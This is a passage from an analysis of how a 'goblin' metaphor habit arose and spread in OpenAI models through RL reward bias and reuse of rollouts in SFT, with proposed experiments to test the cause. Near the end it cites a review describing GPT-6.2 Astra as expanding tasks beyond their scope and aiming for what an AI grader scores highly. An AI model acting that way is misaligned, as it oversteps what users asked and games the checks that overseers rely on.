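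Even a small preference for goblins in the reward can make the word much more common over many thousands of prompts. In one common form of RL, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose two of eight answers mention goblins and score 0.8, while the other six score 0.7. The average is 0.725, so training makes the goblin answers more likely and the rest less likely.

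The audit does not show whether the reward favoured the word itself or a playfulness that tended to come with it. Either could have spread the habit, because RL reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer. But if the reward favoured playfulness in general, penalising goblins might soon lead the model to another playful habit, such as mentioning wizards. Researchers could test this by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again.

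### How the habit spread beyond the prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not obviously explain why goblins appeared in other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

This is what would happen if training made the word more likely everywhere, instead of only with the Nerdy prompt. If training added 1 to the log-odds of "goblin" in every context, it would multiply the word's odds by about 2.7. A word that originally appeared in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary answers and 78 of every 10,000 Nerdy ones would then appear in about 2.7 and 209 of every 10,000. The proportional increases are almost equal, although the absolute increase is far larger with the prompt. Inoculation prompting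 relies instead on a trait staying tied to the prompt used in training.

OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training. The comparison supports this, but something else in the same training run, such as another reward that favoured lively metaphors, could also have raised both rates. A run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between the two explanations.

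An outside test suggested a different explanation. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports asking five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, four short questions ten times each. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 chose a giraffe every time. It also never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.2 said "goblin" most often, giving it as the creature five times and as its favourite word of the form "g…n" eight times. The post took these results as evidence against a training artefact and leaned towards explaining the goblins as a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

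These questions didn't test the behaviour well. The model used goblins as metaphors when explaining other things, and a model can do that often without naming a goblin when asked for an animal. The samples were also small, since ten answers without a goblin are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

Neither investigation fully explains why the metaphors involved goblins. Comments on *goblin mode 24 hours later* point out that programmers' slang has long included fantasy creatures, and quote an early Unix manual in which a gnome collects the characters a user types. Pretraining may therefore have linked nerdy writing with such creatures before any reward amplified the link.

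### The loop through reused answers

The reward explains how one model could acquire the habit. OpenAI described a loop to explain how the habit grew from one generation to the next. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers contain creatures. Creatures then become more common in the model's rollouts. Developers use some of these rollouts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the model trained on them becomes more likely to mention creatures.

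A simple calculation shows how the parts of the loop interact. Let *r* be the rate of goblin mentions, *k* the factor by which RL multiplies it, and *f* the share of the next model's SFT data that consists of reused rollouts. If the other data contain no goblins and SFT reproduces the rate in its data exactly, the rate after SFT changes from one generation to the next by:

*r*(next) = *f* × *k* × *r*

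With invented values of 0.5 for *f* and 3 for *k*, the rate grows by half in each generation, from 16 mentions in 10,000 answers to 54 after three generations. If developers remove the reward, so that *k* is 1, the rate halves in each generation and falls from 16 to 2 after three. The first models trained after the change still inherit some of the habit.

OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search did not measure how much these examples changed the model, so this part of the loop is an inference. Comparing the data with the SFT data of a model from before the habit appeared would at least show whether the words had become more common.

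### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. If former Nerdy users began to see goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, the total would drop by about 66%. But retiring the personality changed only the prompts that the model received, so the tendency that produced the other third of the mentions was still in the weights.

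GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause. The reused rollouts in its SFT data are one likely source. The Nerdy reward may also have remained in its RL training, and the published evidence is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

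Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added the instruction that Willison later reproduced. It also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. The four fixes act at different levels:

| Fix | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in Codex | The prompt in one product | The tendency in the weights, and its effects in other products |
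| Retiring Nerdy | The prompt that produced most of the mentions | The tendency in the weights, and rollouts already collected |
| Removing the reward | The RL training of later models | Existing models, and rollouts already collected |
| Filtering creature words | The training data of later models | Existing models, and playful examples without the listed words |

Of OpenAI's fixes, only removing the reward and filtering the training data address the cause, and both came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. In early May, a writer for TidBITS, an Apple news site, found goblins throughout a long ChatGPT conversation about a presentation, including a "spreadsheet goblin" and a "file-format goblin wearing a necktie". The instruction covered Codex and not ChatGPT, and the changes to training had probably not yet reached the model the writer was using, though TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s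 Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) presents the goblins as a failure of the fixes.

One of the metaphors in that conversation referred to an earlier goblin. A model continues from its own text, so mentioning one goblin makes another mention more likely. Ten mentions in one conversation are therefore much weaker evidence than one mention in each of ten conversations.

The instruction may also have had side effects. *goblin mode 24 hours later* reports that GPT-5.5, when asked whether goblins were good or bad, answered "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt. Any part of that prompt, which is more than 3,500 words long, could have caused the difference. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, so anyone could test how much those lines contribute to this reversal and to the suppression of goblins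 in ordinary coding work.

Filtering out answers by keyword may not prevent the habit. As with Gemini's date confusion, the remaining answers might be enough to produce it, because playful answers that mention no creatures could still teach a later model the style that led to the goblins. Researchers could test this with post-training diffing, by replacing the playful answers with plain ones from another model.

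### The retraining experiment that would confirm the cause

OpenAI found by direct comparison that goblin mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, that the reward favoured them, and that they rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt. Its account doesn't include an experiment that retrains the model with one suspected cause removed and everything else kept the same. A later model without goblins would not show which cause was responsible, because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together.

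The experiment would need at least four versions of one model, all starting from the same checkpoint:

| | Creature answers kept in the SFT data | Creature answers replaced with plain ones |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy reward on | Both suspected causes | Reward only |
| Nerdy reward off | Data only | Neither |

Researchers would then compare how often each version mentions goblins on ordinary prompts, without the Nerdy instruction. If OpenAI is right, the version with neither cause should mention them least, and adding either cause alone should raise the rate. If the version with neither cause still mentions goblins as often as the others, something else must be responsible, perhaps pretraining or another reward.

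Counting goblin mentions would be the difficult part, because they are rare. If goblins appear in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary answers, a test with 100,000 answers per version might find 10 mentions in one version and 20 in another, and that difference could be due to chance. Researchers could instead give every version the same unfinished sentences and record the probability each assigns to "goblin" as the next word. This requires far fewer samples, but they would still have to train several copies of each version to see how much the results vary between training runs.

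A smaller experiment could test the last step of the loop. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a paper on how fine-tuned habits generalise, describes a suitable dataset. The researchers sampled 10,000 user prompts from a public supervised fine-tuning (SFT) collection and had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer them. The system prompt combined the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt with an instruction to always include a goblin. In one example, a user asks for the time in Perth and the model's answer includes ancient goblin wisdom. The researchers kept only the answers that included a goblin and set aside 1,000 prompts for testing.

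Every answer in this dataset mentions a goblin, but presumably only a small share of the answers in OpenAI's SFT data did. Diluting the goblin answers to 1% or 0.1% of a larger dataset would show how few are enough for a model to learn the habit. Testing the effect of the reward would still require RL.

### Whether later models still do it

Nobody seems to have published a count of creature words for any model from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2, so it is unclear whether the fixes worked. OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with GPT-5.6 models on 6 August 2026, which moved many users off a generation known to overuse such words. GPT-5.6 may have been the first generation trained with the corrected reward and the filtered data, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

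Reviews provide only weak evidence, because a reviewer with more serious problems to describe might not mention an occasional goblin. For example, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opens with complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra misjudges what users want, expands tasks beyond their scope and aims for what an AI grader will score highly.

OpenAI could settle the question by repeating its original count on current ChatGPT traffic. It would also need to look for new tics, because a model that has stopped mentioning goblins may now overuse another word that is not on the old list.
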